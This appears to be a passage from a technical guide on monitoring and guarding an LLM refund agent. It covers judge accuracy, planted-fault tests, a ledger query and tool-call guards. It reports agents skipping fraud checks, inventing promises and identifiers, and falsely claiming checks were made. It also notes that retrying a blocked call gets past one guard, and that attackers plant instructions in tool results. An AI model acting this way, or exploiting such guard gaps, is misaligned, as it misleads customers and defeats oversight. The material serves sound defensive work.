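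On average, two judges gave the same verdict on 84.2% of conversations. Most conversations failed, so two judges would often agree by chance. The average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52, ranging from 0.41 to 0.65 across pairs of judges.

The study has no human labels, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.5 was too strict or Gemma-4-31B too lenient. Each judge also scored each conversation only once. The gap between the rule-based and judged pass rates is also hard to interpret. Part of it reflects things that only a judge can assess, but the rules were quite basic and didn't check the order of calls, even though a program can do that.

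### How judges go wrong

To measure a judge's errors, a tester needs conversations with known faults. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) created 318 contact-centre conversations by giving a simulated agent some altered guidelines. The judge saw the original guidelines, and the team knew which turns broke them because it had made the changes. The team also searched for violations that another LLM judge had missed, so the violations in this test are probably harder to detect than ordinary ones.

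GPT-5 detected 78–84% of the turns with a violation, depending on the industry. Gemini 3 Pro detected 91–95%, but it labelled every turn correctly in only 49–57% of conversations, a stricter measure that also required it to identify which guideline applied.

Yang and colleagues then examined GPT-5's mistakes. It was sometimes too strict on turns that followed the guidelines, for example by requiring exact wording when a paraphrase was allowed, and often too lenient on turns with a violation. In 31 of the 117 missed healthcare violations that the team reviewed, GPT-5 overlooked evidence, such as the agent's failure to ask for a document upload.

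Of the 256 missed violations reviewed, 180 occurred because GPT-5 matched the turn to the wrong guideline. A checklist may help because the judge checks one requirement at a time and doesn't have to work out which of several similar rules applies.

### One planted fault at a time

The conversations in *CompliBench* contain several violations each. Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* introduces one fault at a time, using the simulated support desk described earlier. A fixed script handles every request correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy, checking eligibility, paying or escalating, and replying. A second program makes one change to this list of calls and runs the new list in a fresh copy of the environment. The tool results therefore come from actually running the altered calls, and nobody has to label the run by hand.

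This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six faults, which Mohammadi mixed with 100 clean ones. The judges were two fairly small models from 2024, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Qwen2.5 judged the runs in two ways. In one, it saw only the request and the final reply. In the other, it saw every step, had to check each against the procedure, and was told that "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure".

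| Fault | Rule checker | 14B, request and reply | 14B, every step | 8B, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the order again instead of the refund policy | 0% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | 100% | 34% | 100% | 94% |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | 100% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
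| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 50% | 18% | 100% |
| None (clean runs wrongly flagged) | 0% | 33% | 0% | 100% |

The first four faults leave the final reply exactly as it was in the clean run, so the judge that saw only the request and reply could not have detected them. It still flagged 74% of the refunds made without an eligibility check.

#### Paired discrimination

To separate detection from luck, the tester can compare each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

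paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

Suppose the shop takes ten correct refunds, deletes the fraud check from a copy of each, and gives all 20 runs to three judges.

| Judge | Originals flagged | Edited copies flagged | Recall | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the request and reply | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 |
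| Flags every run | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Reads the trace | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.80 |

The first judge flags four of the refunds because of something else in the replies, whether or not the agent made the check. A tester who looked only at recall would conclude that it detects 40% of the skipped checks. The second judge is useless even though its recall is perfect.

In Mohammadi's experiment, the reply-only judge had a recall of 34–76% on the four faults that don't change the reply, but its paired discrimination was zero on each. Its recall depended on the kind of request. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 clean runs that the desk escalated because the purchase was too old, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The judge's recall was high on skipped eligibility checks because they occurred only in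 refund runs.

The same model caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs when it was given every step and had to check each one. Its paired discrimination was 1.00.

#### Was it the trace or the instructions?

The two judges differed in both what they saw and what Mohammadi asked them to do, so a later experiment separated these two differences. When the 14B model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on the same four faults was 0.69. It still caught all 50 refunds made without the eligibility check and all 50 refunds of the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups.

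So the trace was necessary to detect any fault that the reply didn't reveal. The instruction to check each step mattered for detecting the less obvious faults, and it takes almost no effort to include.

#### The promise nobody checked

The step-by-step judge did badly on invented promises. In one run, the agent ended its reply by claiming it had also cancelled a subscription, but the tool results showed no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with 92% confidence.

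Mohammadi used four invented sentences. The judge caught the one about an apology voucher all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. This is a serious gap for a shop that uses a judge because code can't read messages. That is why the sample prompt includes the third question, although the experiment didn't test a separate check of the reply. The shop could also try a separate prompt that covers only the reply.

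Asking the judge three times and taking the majority verdict took about three times as long and didn't help. For 32 of the 42 promises the majority missed, all three answers were wrong. The judge was also better at finding faults than at classifying them. It gave the wrong type in 74 of its 257 detections, so its labels aren't reliable enough for a shop to use them to count skipped checks.

### What the rule checker caught and missed

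Mohammadi's rule checker has eight rules and needs no language model. It found every refund without the eligibility check and every fault of three other types, and it flagged no clean runs.

The detector missed all 50 repeated order lookups because no rule required the agent to read the refund policy. It also missed all 50 invented promises because no rule checked the reply. Mohammadi later wrote a stricter rule requiring the script's full sequence of calls, which caught all 50 repeated lookups and still flagged none of the clean runs.

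It worked much less well on runs with a real model as the agent. Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 requests, and the original checker found no problem in 47 of them. The stricter rule flagged 27 of those 47. The agent had escalated more than once in 25 of the flagged runs, escalated without checking eligibility in 17, and looked up the customer twice in two. Some runs fell into more than one group.

Most of these runs are probably not breaches, because the written procedure requires the eligibility check before moving money, and escalating a request doesn't move any. Like other reference sequences, the strict rule can flag correct runs that depart from the sequence. It had no false alarms on the clean runs only because the script that produced them always used the same sequence, so a detector also needs testing on correct runs that vary.

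### The judge that flagged nearly everything

The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was slightly below zero. Its F1 score of 0.85, well above the reply-only judge's 0.71, looks respectable only because three quarters of the test runs were faulty.

The model made some use of the trace. In 222 of its 297 correct flags, it named the step where the fault was. But it gave only 15 different explanations across all 400 runs, and its decisions about which runs to flag were useless.

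A small model may still work as a judge if it is trained for the task. In *CompliBench*, Qwen3-8B detected only 26–32% of violations before this training. After Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,400 examples from the airline industry, it detected 87–89%, more than GPT-5, and it did about as well in healthcare and insurance as in airlines. But the training and test conversations came from the same generator, so it might do worse on real ones.

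### Planted faults and real ones

All the *trajectory-judge* figures come from one simulated support desk and two small, older models. A current frontier model would probably do better on the invented promises, but the experiment can't show by how much. A stronger model would not improve the reply-only judge's zero discrimination, because no model can detect a fault that leaves its input unchanged.

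The planted faults also weren't much like the agent's own. Of the 60 requests that Qwen2.5 14B handled, 13 ended in a fault that the checker could detect. In all 13 the agent had stopped too early, and none was a refund without an eligibility check. The planted early stops were easy to recognise because they ended with a message saying the agent was still looking into the request, whereas the real ones often ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution.

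The step-by-step judge had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the later experiment, but it caught only 6 of the 13 real ones. It also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, and all 4 contained a repeated call. The samples are small, and the same model acted as both agent and judge, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a detector's performance on planted faults will carry over to live traffic.

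### When most runs are sound

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. If p is the share of faulty runs, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The step-by-step judge had no false alarms in 100 clean runs, which would give it perfect precision. But 100 runs are too few to establish that its false-alarm rate is zero. The 95% confidence interval goes up to 3.6%. (The earlier table for skip rates gives 3% for 100 runs because it uses a one-sided bound.)

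The next table assumes a false-alarm rate of 3.6% and the judge's overall recall of 86%. The counts are per 1,000 runs.

| Share of faulty runs | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.9 | 34.4 | 55% |
| 1% | 8.6 | 35.9 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 36.2 | 2% |

At a fault rate of 5%, nearly half of the flagged runs could be sound. At 0.1%, staff might read about 43 flagged runs for each one with a fault. Even at a fault rate of 5%, only 9% of the runs flagged by the reply-only judge would have a fault.

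To show that precision is at least 90% when 5% of runs are faulty, the shop would need to show that the false-alarm rate is no more than about 0.5%. With the one-sided bound, that takes about 600 clean runs with no false alarms. The number of clean runs required grows as faults become rarer.

Lowering the threshold for a flag makes a larger share of flags wrong. When Mohammadi flagged a run if any of the judge's three answers did, recall on invented promises rose from 16% to 36%, but overall precision at a 5% fault rate fell from 82% to 70%. That could be worthwhile if a person reads every flagged run, but not if a flag automatically blocks the customer's refund.

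Base rates are another reason to use a trace rule to detect skipped fraud checks. On a complete log, the rule should produce almost no false alarms, so its precision stays high even when skips are rare.

### Testing the shop's own detector

The shop can use the same method on its own detector, whether that is a trace rule, a judge or both.

Testing the detector starts with traces that a person has confirmed are correct. They should cover different customers, orders and ways of doing the job, including runs in which the agent read the order twice or checked the fraud status early. A hundred nearly identical refunds would be a poor test for false alarms.

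For each trace, the tester makes a copy without the `check_fraud_status` request and its result, and changes nothing else. Several details can spoil the comparison:

- The event numbers have to be consecutive again. Otherwise a program that tests for gaps will report an incomplete log and never apply the fraud rule.
- The agent's messages shouldn't mention the check. If the agent still writes "your account is clear", a judge may flag the false claim and not the missing call.
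- The fraud rule also accepts a "clear" from another conversation in the last 30 minutes, so the tester has to remove that too.
- If later calls depend on the deleted one, the tester should run them again in a test environment so that their results fit the new trace.

The tester can make other copies in which the check comes after the refund, runs on customer C-280, or returns "under review". To test a judge, the tester can delete the customer's agreement or the sentence that states the amount. Some harmless changes, such as an extra order lookup, are also worth making, because a detector that flags those may be reacting to anything unusual.

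The detector then receives the originals and copies in random order, with no sign of which is which. Each pair has four possible results. With 100 pairs, they might be:

| Original | Copy without the fraud check | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| not flagged | flagged | 91 |
| flagged | flagged | 3 |
| not flagged | not flagged | 5 |
| flagged | not flagged | 1 |

Recall is 94%, the false-alarm rate is 4%, and the paired discrimination is 0.94 − 0.04 = 0.90. The tester should read the last three groups and, in the first group, check that the detector pointed to the unchecked refund rather than another line. Calculating results separately for each kind of request also helps, since the reply-only judge's false alarms were all in three of the six kinds.

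#### Labelling real runs

Next, people should label a sample of real runs without seeing the detector's verdicts. Two people should label at least some of the same runs. If they often disagree, the policy is probably too vague for a judge as well. The shop should also set aside some labelled runs and not use them to improve the prompt, a precaution that *CXBENCH* didn't take.

The sample has to include runs that the detector didn't flag, or the shop will learn about false alarms but not about missed faults. Suppose the detector flags 40 of 1,000 refunds, and reviewers confirm 30 of them. They then read 300 of the other 960 and find no faults. The upper bound on the fault rate among unflagged runs is about 1%, so the detector could have missed nearly ten faults, and its recall could be as low as about 76%.

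The shop should repeat the paired test whenever it changes the judge's model, its prompt or the software that runs it. With the same model and prompt, Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs before an update to that software and 23 after it.

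## Checking live conversations and stopping the action in time

The shop can look for skipped fraud checks in live traffic without reading any conversations. Its payment system records refunds, and the fraud service logs every status it returns. The shop can join the two sets of records to list the refunds that had no valid check.

### The ledger query

The query below applies the whole fraud rule. It lists a refund unless the fraud service returned "clear" for the order's owner in the previous 30 minutes and has returned no other status since.

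```sql
SELECT r.refund_id, r.order_id, o.customer_id, r.amount
FROM refunds r
LEFT JOIN orders o ON o.order_id = r.order_id
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM fraud_log f
  WHERE f.customer_id = o.customer_id
    AND f.status = 'clear'
    AND f.answered_at < r.requested_at
    AND f.answered_at > r.requested_at - INTERVAL '30 minutes'
    AND NOT EXISTS (
      SELECT 1 FROM fraud_log g
      WHERE g.customer_id = f.customer_id
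        AND g.status <> 'clear'
        AND g.answered_at > f.answered_at
        AND g.answered_at < r.requested_at));
```

If the order has no known owner, the refund appears in the list with an empty customer number, and a person should look at it. The query ignores a timed-out fraud check if the log leaves its status empty. If the fraud service writes "timeout" in the status column, the query has to exclude that value.

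`requested_at` should record when the model wrote the request, not when the payment system received it. Otherwise, an agent that sends the check and the refund in one batch could pass.

The ledger also contains only refunds that went through, so the query doesn't count unchecked requests that the payment system rejected. The query accepts a "clear" that somebody else obtained, for example a colleague who looked up Ines Moreau ten minutes earlier. The rule as written allows that. If the shop wants the agent to make its own check, both tables need a conversation number to join on.

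These logs are better evidence than the agent's account of what it did. The model can write "I've checked your account" whether or not it made the call, but the fraud service records an entry only when it receives a request. The log is also independent of the agent's harness, which can lose or shorten parts of the trace.

A server log still can't show where the agent got its arguments. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a retail run in which the customer didn't want to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, which nobody had given it, and the tool accepted this. A log of identity checks would show a successful lookup. The refund query is less exposed to this fault because it takes the customer from the order records, so a "clear" result for another customer doesn't count.

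### What to record and which conversations to read

To investigate a refund that the query lists, staff need to be able to get from its ledger entry to the matching trace. The shop's services should therefore store the conversation number and call ID that the harness sends with each request. The trace should include the model, prompt and harness versions, so that staff can see whether skips began after one of them changed.

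If the shop uses a guard, meaning a model or program that can block calls, the trace should also record the guard's verdicts and errors. PolicyGuide, the workflow system by Kang and colleagues, lets the conversation continue when its reviewing model fails. Without a record of the failure, staff would assume the model had reviewed the call.

The query checks every refund for a skipped fraud check, so the shop needs to sample conversations only for faults that can't be found without reading them, such as a refund the customer never agreed to. An LLM judge can read many more conversations than staff can. But when faults are rare, most of its flags may be false alarms, so a person should confirm each one before it counts as a fault. People should also read a random sample of the conversations the judge passed.

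Staff will probably want to read more of the expensive refunds. That is sensible, but it distorts the overall fault rate unless the shop corrects for it. Suppose staff read all refunds above €200 and a random tenth of the others:

| Refunds | Total | Read | Faults found | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above €200 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| €200 or less | 950 | 95 | 1 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 145 | 3 | 12 |

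The estimated fault rate is 12 in 1,000 conversations, or 1.2%. This is a better estimate than the raw rate of 2.1% (three faults in 145 conversations) because each of the smaller refunds that staff read represents ten. It is still rough, since ten of the 12 estimated faults come from a single conversation. Conversations that staff chose because of a complaint or a judge's flag belong in a separate count.

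### Four ways to prevent an unchecked refund

The query finds a skip only after the agent has requested the refund. The shop can also try to prevent skips. The table lists four ways to do this, from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder in the prompt | almost nothing | the agent can ignore it |
| Second model reviews the proposed call | money and several seconds per review | the reviewer's mistakes, and steps that don't lead to a reviewed call |
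| Program blocks the call | writing and maintaining rules; little delay | rules that need interpretation, and calls that don't pass through the program |
| Refund tool performs or demands the check | changes to the payment software | other tools that move money, and rules that need interpretation |

#### Reminders

A reminder is worth trying first because it is easy to add, but the agent usually has the policy in its prompt already. Palumbo and colleagues tested a system of several GPT-4.1 agents that had to get a supervisor's approval before reading drug-label data. With only instructions in the prompt, the agents read data without approval 40 times in 15 runs, and no run was fully compliant.

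More detailed instructions can help an agent follow a procedure but make its results worse. Kang and colleagues put a complete workflow into the prompt of a GPT 5.4 agent. On telecom tasks, the agent reached the right result and followed the procedure in 63 of 160 runs, up from 28. But on 40 retail tasks, the share that it completed in all four attempts fell from 57.5% to 35%. A shop that adds a long procedure to its prompt should measure completed refunds as well as skipped checks.

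Asking the agent to review its own call works a little better. In *PolicyGuard*, a GPT 5.4 agent succeeded in all four attempts on 46% of airline tasks. That share rose to 50% when the agent had to reconsider each write call using the policy and a checklist, and to 58% when a separate instance of the same model did the review.

#### A second model: PolicyGuard

That separate reviewer is PolicyGuard, which the team published in June 2026. It reviews every write call before the software carries it out and lets read calls through. The reviewing model receives the proposed call, the policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation, including tool results. It marks each checklist item as met or not met and passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent a message of one to three sentences stating what is missing. At the refund desk, the message could be "Check the fraud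 status of C-208 before you issue this refund."

GPT 5.4 wrote the checklists from the policy, and another model call reviewed them. The team compared the airline checklists with the policy by hand. Of 43 requirements, the checklists covered 34 exactly and eight partly, and missed one. The checklists also gave a free baggage allowance of three bags where the policy allows four. The reviewing model receives the policy too, so it may detect such errors, but a person should still read the checklist before using it.

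The main test had 50 airline tasks with four attempts each. The same model acted as agent and reviewer.

| Model | All four attempts right, alone | With PolicyGuard | Added time per conversation | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 58% | 13 s | 1.1 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 19 s | 1.6 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 45 s | 0.7 cents |

Most of the improvement came from the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse. With PolicyGuard, all three agents got every one of these right in all four attempts. On the 26 tasks that required an action, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. In retail and telecom, which the team tested only with GPT 5.4, the agent consistently completed one more task out of 114 in each domain with PolicyGuard.

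The reviewer also blocked some valid calls. One customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and Gemini blocked the call because the answer wasn't literally "yes". The agent completed this task four times out of four without the guard but only once with it. In two other cases, the reviewer accepted the agent's unsupported claims, such as that a certain flight existed. The airline's own tool rejected both calls, so it is worth keeping checks in the tools even when a model reviews the calls.

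#### A second model that follows the whole procedure: PolicyGuide

PolicyGuard intervenes only when the agent proposes a write call. It can therefore stop a refund if the agent skipped the fraud check, but it would not intervene when a telecom support agent gives a customer instructions in the wrong order without making a write call.

PolicyGuide, which the same three researchers presented in August 2026, is meant to cover these steps. A language model first turns the policy into a graph of required steps. Before each of the agent's replies to the customer, a second model identifies which step each request has reached and instructs the agent on what to do next. The software stores each request's place in the graph, so the model doesn't have to keep track of it.

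The team ran each of 40 telecom tasks four times with GPT 5.4. A run counted as valid if it reached the right result and met every applicable item on a list of required steps that two of the researchers wrote.

| Setup | Right result | Valid in result and process | Valid share of all 160 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 79 | 28 | 17.5% |
| With PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 | 13.1% |
| With PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 | 56.2% |

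This is a large improvement, but part of it comes from completing more tasks. Of PolicyGuide's 142 successful runs, 52 still broke the procedure, so only 63% followed it. When the agent had the workflow in its prompt and no second model, 81% of successful runs followed the procedure, but only 78 runs reached the right result.

The June paper reports that PolicyGuard slightly improved results in telecom, while the August paper reports a lower share of valid runs with PolicyGuard than with the agent alone. Both can be right because the June figures cover only the result. In the August runs, PolicyGuard also raised the number with the correct result from 79 to 88, but it couldn't correct steps that involved no write call. The drop from 28 to 21 valid runs is small enough to be chance, so it isn't good evidence that PolicyGuard makes agents less careful.

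The papers also classify the same 114 telecom tasks differently. The June paper counts 26 tasks as requiring an action, and the agent's success rate on those is 54%. The August paper counts 71, and the success rate is 4%. Both report that the agent alone completed about 19% of the 114 tasks in all four attempts, so the overall figures are safer to compare than the breakdowns.

PolicyGuide is much more expensive than PolicyGuard. It added 34 to 56 cents per conversation, or $340 to $560 a month for 1,000 refunds, and conversations took more than five times as long.

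PolicyGuide could also let an agent skip a fraud check, because it blocks only the first unauthorised write call after each customer message. This gives the agent a chance to correct itself, but an agent that repeats the call before the customer writes again can get it through. Kang and colleagues forced a retry in 13 saved conversations, and the call went through every time. They advise against using PolicyGuide as the only control on high-stakes actions.

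#### A program that blocks the call

A program can check the fraud rule without a second model. The trace program described earlier could run before each refund instead of afterwards and block any request that breaks the rule. Palumbo and colleagues built a general system like this, called FORGE. It intercepts a call, collects facts about the call and everything that led up to it, and applies rules written in Datalog, a language for querying databases. If a rule forbids the call, FORGE blocks it and sends the agent the reason.

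In a simplified form, the refund rule could be:

```
Allow(a) :-
    RefundRequest(a, order),
    Owner(order, customer),
    ValidClear(a, customer).
```

This rule permits refund request `a` if the order has an owner and that customer has a valid "clear" at the time of the request. Further rules would define `ValidClear`, and the system would block any refund that no rule permits. If the shop instead wrote a rule forbidding refunds to owners without a valid "clear", that rule wouldn't apply to an order with no known owner, and the refund would go through.

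FORGE guarantees that the agent can't break a rule if every relevant call passes through the system and the recorded facts are accurate. The guarantee covers only the rules as written. A language model can translate a policy into Datalog, but it may leave out a condition, so a person has to check the translation against the policy.

The checks are fast enough to run during live conversations. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond. Across the airline and retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*, conversations took at most 7% longer and cost at most 4% more.

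#### A refund tool that performs or demands the check

The strongest measure is to change `issue_refund` itself so that it queries the fraud service and pays only if the status is "clear". An agent that skips the check then can't cause an unchecked refund through this tool, whatever its prompt or harness.

Alternatively, the fraud service can return a clearance code with every "clear" status, and `issue_refund` can require that code as an argument. The payment system then confirms that the code belongs to the order's owner, that it is less than 30 minutes old, and that no later status cancels it. An invented code would fail. The agent still runs the fraud check, so it knows the status before it promises Ines Moreau anything.

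Sah and colleagues propose a related but weaker measure, in which a program rejects any identifier that didn't appear in an earlier tool result. This would block the invented John Doe, but it wouldn't stop an agent from using the real fraud status of C-280 for an order that belongs to C-208.

With either version of the tool, the shop needs a plan for when the fraud service is down, since every refund will have to wait. The shop also has to apply the same condition to every other way of paying a customer, including store credit and payments that staff make through their own screens.

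### Does blocking reduce completed tasks?

A guard that blocks unsafe calls may also prevent customers from getting what they are owed. In March 2026, Sah and colleagues measured this in 2,970 runs on the original *τ-bench*, with two small open models. In the strictest setup, the same model planned each step, proposed a call and then reviewed it against the policy. The table compares this setup with the agent alone. "Safe success" means the run reached the right result and an audit program found no violation.

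| Model and domain | Success, alone / reviewed | Safe success, alone / reviewed | Text processed, compared with agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 21.5% | 0.0% / 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 25.3% | 0.7% / 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 2.9% | 2.0 times |

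The paper calls the extra processing the verifier tax, and these agents gained very little from it. Sah and colleagues conclude that a reviewer can find violations but that agents often can't recover from a block. That may be true of these models, but the results are weak evidence for it because the agents failed most tasks with or without a block. Runs succeeded 18.7% of the time when the reviewer rejected a call and there was no other error, and only 21.3% of the time when there was no rejection or error.

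The safety figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that the reviewer caught 94% of forbidden calls by GPT-OSS-20B in retail, yet the audit found a violation in nearly every successful run. The reviewer and the audit probably applied different criteria. The audit counted any identifier that didn't come from the shop's records as a violation, which, read literally, would include a customer number the customer had typed in.

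After three rejections in a row, the software carried out the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, but a refund desk should send such a case to a colleague instead.

Stronger agents recover much better from blocked calls. When FORGE enforced the approval rule for drug-label data, it blocked 40 calls across 15 runs. The agents then got the approval and reached the right answer in all 15 runs; they had also reached the right answer every time without enforcement. On *τ²-Bench*, enforcement raised the average success of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by almost seven percentage points on airline tasks, to 81.5%, and by about one point on retail tasks, to 87.4%. The airline gain came almost entirely from tasks where FORGE had blocked at least one call. Blocking can improve results because some tasks require a refusal, and because the agent learns what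 it forgot.

Strict or poorly informed rules can still make agents less successful at their tasks. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on tasks where attackers had planted instructions in the tool results. Their own policy reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. *PolicyGuard* reports that ToolGuard, a code-based guard that can look up records but can't read the conversation, reduced consistent success for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72% to 58%.

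The fraud rule is less likely to cause this kind of harm because an agent can satisfy it with one lookup. A shop can check this by first running the rule for a few weeks without blocking anything. Staff then review the refunds it would have blocked and count the legitimate ones.

### Why leave any check to the agent?

If the refund tool can enforce the fraud rule, the shop has little reason to rely on the agent for it. But the payment software may belong to another company, or the policy may change faster than developers can update the tool. In those cases, the next best option is to enforce the rule in a program between the agent and the tool.

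Some checks, however, depend on what the customer said. *PolicyGuard* lists the 43 requirements of the airline policy in *τ²-Bench*, along with the evidence each one needs. A program can verify 14 of them from the arguments of the write call and another 10 from the company's records alone. The remaining 19 depend at least partly on the conversation, for example on whether the customer confirmed the booking or why she wants to cancel.

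A model that reviews an agent's tool calls needs the conversation to judge whether they are valid. When one team removed the customer's and agent's messages from the reviewing model's input, the agent failed all 104 runs on tasks that required an action. With the messages, it succeeded in 26% of runs on those tasks. Without them, the reviewing model couldn't check whether a customer had agreed to anything, so it blocked valid calls along with invalid ones.

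The shop can move some of these checks into software by changing how it asks customers for confirmation. It can show Ines Moreau a button marked "Refund €38.50 to my card", and the payment system can require her to press it before issuing the refund. Nobody then has to decide whether "go ahead, I suppose" counts as agreement. Other questions will always need judgement, such as whether her photo shows a cracked kettle or whether her complaint is unusual enough to pass to a colleague. The shop can use a reviewing model for those and send doubtful or expensive cases to staff.

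Even when the tool enforces the fraud rule, the agent should read the status early in the conversation. Otherwise it may promise a refund that the tool then blocks.

### When the query finds a skip

If the money hasn't left yet, staff should hold the refund. They then need to find out what the customer's status was when the agent requested the refund, because a review may have started or ended since. If the customer was clear at the time, the shop can release the payment without bothering her, but the run still counts as a skip. If she was under review and the shop has already paid, the fraud team has to decide whether to recover the money.

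Staff can then look for similar cases by running the query over the past few months and grouping the results by model, prompt and harness version. If the skips begin on the day of a prompt change, that change is the likely cause, and the shop can go back to the old prompt. If they cluster around timeouts of the fraud service, the agent may be giving up on the check and issuing the refund anyway. The shop should run the same query for store credit and any other action that needs a fraud check. Until it fixes the cause, it can block unchecked refunds or send all refunds to staff.

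The tester should then turn the trace into a test case by removing personal data and recreating the conversation and records as a matched pair. The tester first runs both versions many times on the agent that made the mistake. If the agent never skips the check, the test probably leaves out whatever caused the skip, such as a timeout or a very long conversation. Once the test reproduces the fault, the tester can run it on the corrected agent and rerun it after every later change of model, prompt or harness.
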